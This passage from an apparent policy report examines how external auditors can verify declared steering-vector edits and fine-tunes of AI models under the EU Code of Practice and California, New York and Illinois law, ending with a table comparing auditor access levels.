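The company still has to limit which results it returns. Casper and colleagues warn that products of weights and activations may allow an outsider to reconstruct the weights, and the algebra is simple. Suppose an auditor records the inputs and outputs of a matrix $W$ of width 4,096 for 4,096 tokens whose inputs are linearly independent. With the inputs as the columns of $H$ and the outputs as the columns of $Y$,

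$$Y = WH, \qquad W = YH^{-1}$$

and the auditor has all 16.8 million weights. For a declared direction $v$, however, the server could return only $v^\top W h$, one number per token. However many tokens the auditor tried, those numbers would reveal at most the 4,096 entries of $v^\top W$. They would still be enough to check a declared ablation, which should make every one of them zero. A fine-tune without a declared direction has no such shortcut. The check says nothing about other changes, though, and the auditor has to trust the server's answers unless the hardware can attest to them.

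In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) say they would prefer evaluators to work at the developer's offices but consider this unfeasible for now. They focus instead on remote access, protected by secure enclaves (hardware that keeps a computation hidden from outsiders), contracts and confidentiality agreements. Their list of tests for outside evaluators includes steering vectors and comparisons of a model's safety before and after fine-tuning. They also point to the EU's Digital Services Act, under which auditors of very large online platforms can examine source code. The technology for protecting remote access is less ready than the legal precedents. According to *Expanding External Access*, it needs to become more efficient on large computations, and enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

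### What the European code offers

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* has the most specific rules on access. It is part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in 2025. Developers of the most advanced models can choose to sign the Code as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter was written on the assumption that the Act's obligations for such models would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

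Signatories must give independent evaluators "adequate" access, which includes, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, raw output scores and the version of the model with the fewest safety measures. Evaluators should also get the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), past test results and relevant training data. The chapter describes 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. Weights and steering directions are not on the list, although an evaluator could ask for a direction under "other technical details".

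Much depends on what counts as appropriate. The Code accepts current best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes an access level for each:

- AL1, for minor updates and low-risk models, gives evaluators outputs and minimal information.
- AL2, for large jumps in capability, adds some internals, such as activations or output probabilities, and substantial information.
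- AL3, for the most consequential releases, gives full access to the model and comprehensive information.

An edit that makes a model less flattering would look like a minor update, so under this scheme its evaluator would get only AL1, which is too little access to tell an edit from a fine-tune. The company might not need an outside evaluator at all, because the chapter waives that requirement for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, and a model with a changed tone could easily meet that standard.

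After release, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable version of the model and to the matching version with the fewest safety measures. If a company had added a steering vector to strengthen refusals, evaluators could use the second version as a reference model, though an imperfect one, because the two versions would probably differ in more than the vector.

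The chapter also requires a signatory to update its report to the EU's AI Office if a released model's capabilities or tendencies change enough to undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new risk assessment before releasing the changed model. The chapter's examples include "further post-training" but not steering. However, the test is how much the model changes, so a steering vector with the same effect as a fine-tune should be treated the same way. The updated report includes a changelog and describes every safety measure, so a refusal vector should appear in it. The AI Office normally sees the report without redactions, while the public gets at most a summary.

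A company could still argue that the chapter doesn't apply to a vector stored in its serving software, because the chapter covers models and not AI systems, and the vector could belong to either. Risk assessments should, however, take the surrounding software into account. The risks the chapter specifies are weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, so an undeclared sales pitch for warranties would be unlikely to qualify. The Commission's own powers, including demands for access to models, began on August 2, 2026, according to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

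### What three American states require

California, New York and Illinois regulate models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, and most of the duties they impose apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The customer-service company would almost certainly be exempt, and its auditor would have only the access agreed by contract.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026, and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the reports the two laws require as identical. Neither state requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out, so neither gives auditors access to weights, activations, directions or training records. Large developers only have to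 summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, and a report that none were involved would seem to satisfy this requirement.

Both states considered going further by requiring audits. A 2025 draft of the California bill required annual audits starting in 2030, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that this date would give a young auditing industry time to grow. New York's earlier drafts also required audits, but the final law does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

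All three states require a new transparency report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a model. The developer decides what counts as substantial and must explain how it decides in its published safety framework. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that the commitments in a California framework are legally binding, so a company that promised to report every change in steering strength would have to do so. Another company could define substantial modification by the amount of new training, and would then never have to report a steering edit. The report must include the release date, the intended uses and, for large developers, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, but it doesn't have to include the method used to change the model.

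The laws could also apply differently to edits and training because all three define a "model weight" as a number "adjusted through training". An averaged steering vector doesn't fit that definition. The laws require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification. Read literally, this requirement would not cover an employee secretly adding a vector to the serving software.

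### The Illinois audit

The governor of Illinois signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, but the company can require the auditor to read them on company premises and can restrict copying and note-taking.

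The auditor checks compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks and transparency, and this doesn't always require examining the model. An auditor could confirm that the company published its framework, assessed its risks and assigned responsible staff by reading documents and interviewing people. But the same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company said it had ablated a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens, the auditor could argue that checking this required the weights from before and after, or at least a way to run both models. It's unclear from the Act whether that argument would succeed.

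The auditor's report must describe the methods and the kind of information reviewed. This is one of Casper and colleagues' main recommendations, because readers can't interpret an audit without knowing what the auditor saw. But readers get a redacted version, and DLA Piper (2026) finds no provision that explicitly entitles a state body to the full report.

An annual audit also suits changes that leave lasting records. In December, an auditor can ask for the new weights and the dataset from a fine-tuning run in March, but may find no record of a steering vector that the company turned on in March and off in June. The audited section doesn't require a log of run-time settings.

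### What evaluators had in practice

Outside evaluators have had less access than the European code allows. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, which reviewed evaluations published up to January 2026, found that they often saw only outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. They had days rather than weeks, and often could not verify what the company told them. The UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluation company Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the code's 20 business days. Some other recent evaluations gave outsiders more time and access to the model's reasoning.

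AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, requires that evaluators have "sufficient technical access" to assess whatever they are examining. For a declared edit, that should mean being able to run the model with and without the edit, though the standard doesn't specify which kinds of access are needed in which cases.

In principle, edits are easier than fine-tuning to verify during a short visit, because auditors can easily recompute an averaged vector in a week but can't repeat a commercial training run in that time. However, recomputing the vector requires access to the model's activations, which auditors seldom get.

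The evaluator also has to know that the vector exists. The European code requires companies to give the AI Office the system prompt, which shapes a model's behaviour at run time much as steering does. It doesn't specifically require them to disclose steering settings, and the state laws don't specifically require them to include those settings in transparency reports. Unless a company treats the vector as a safety measure or a material change, disclosing it is voluntary.

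### A direction without the model it belongs to

Suppose the customer-service company sends its auditor the flattery vector, the layer and the strength, but otherwise allows only ordinary conversations with the model. The auditor cannot test the vector's 4,096 numbers, because they are specific to the company's weights, which the auditor doesn't have. The auditor could keep the file and check later whether the company still declares the same vector, but could not tell whether the company uses it.

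For an auditor with outputs-only access, a fine-tuning dataset would be more useful than a vector's numbers, which reverses the usual claim that the vector is more transparent. The auditor can read the dataset for ideas about what to ask the model, as Egler and colleagues' agents did. The contrast prompts behind a vector are readable too, so a company that wants to help should send them with the numbers.

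The vector is useful to an auditor if the company built its system on a public model such as Llama 2. The auditor can then download the original weights, add the vector, test whether its label is accurate, and compare the replies with those from the company's system. For a private model, a switch that turns the steering off would be more useful than the vector.

The table shows what each kind of access allows, assuming the company answers honestly. The second column covers only the European code because the state laws don't distinguish between these materials. Illinois auditors can request any that their compliance audit reasonably requires, and California and New York guarantee none of them.

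| What the auditor has | Offered by the EU code? | Identity | Target | Side effects | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs, for either change | Yes, unless the model is exempt | Can detect a change, but often not its cause | Compare replies, if the old model is available | Test behaviours the auditor thinks of | Only if a prompt brings the change out |
| Output probabilities, for either change | As appropriate | Can detect smaller changes | Can see shifts before replies change | Same, with smaller shifts visible | With the original's scores, can name narrow training subjects; untested on edits |
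| Outputs and the direction, for an edit | Direction not named | Almost no gain | Almost no gain | Almost no gain | No gain |
| Outputs and the dataset, for a fine-tune | Relevant data, as appropriate | Almost no gain | Shows what the training rewarded | Suggests what to test | Helps only if the dataset is complete |
| Activations and the direction, for an edit | Activations as appropriate; direction not named | Can match the shift to the vector, if the original also runs | Can test the label by adding and reversing the vector | Can measure effects at several strengths | May show other shifts at the layers provided |
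| Activations, for a fine-tune | As appropriate | No declared vector to match | With the original, can show a narrow subject | Few clues after broad training | Finds narrow subjects better than broad ones |
| Weights without the original, for an edit | Not named | Cannot recompute the edit | Can test the model, but not the change | No baseline | Finds some ROME edits; misses run-time steering |
| Weights without the original, for a fine-tune | Not named | Cannot isolate the change | Can test the model, but not the change | No baseline | Can search for hidden behaviour, with uncertain results |
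| Weights with the original, for an edit | Not named | Exact, if the edit is in the weights and the formula is known | Can run all the label tests | Can scale or remove the edit | Exact for the file, but not for the serving software |
| Weights with the original, for a fine-tune | Not named | Exact for a declared LoRA file | Can scale or reverse the weight difference | Can scale or reverse the weight difference | Narrow subjects readable, broad training only partly |
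| Both sets of weights and process records, for an edit | Only relevant data named | Can recompute an averaged vector in minutes | Can check whether the prompts fit the label | Prompts offer a few clues | Exact for the file, but not for the serving software |
| Both sets of weights and process records, for a fine-tune | Only relevant data named | Can replay the training, if the company saved enough | Can read the data or examine the reward | Data suggests what to test | A full replay accounts for the file, but not for the serving software |
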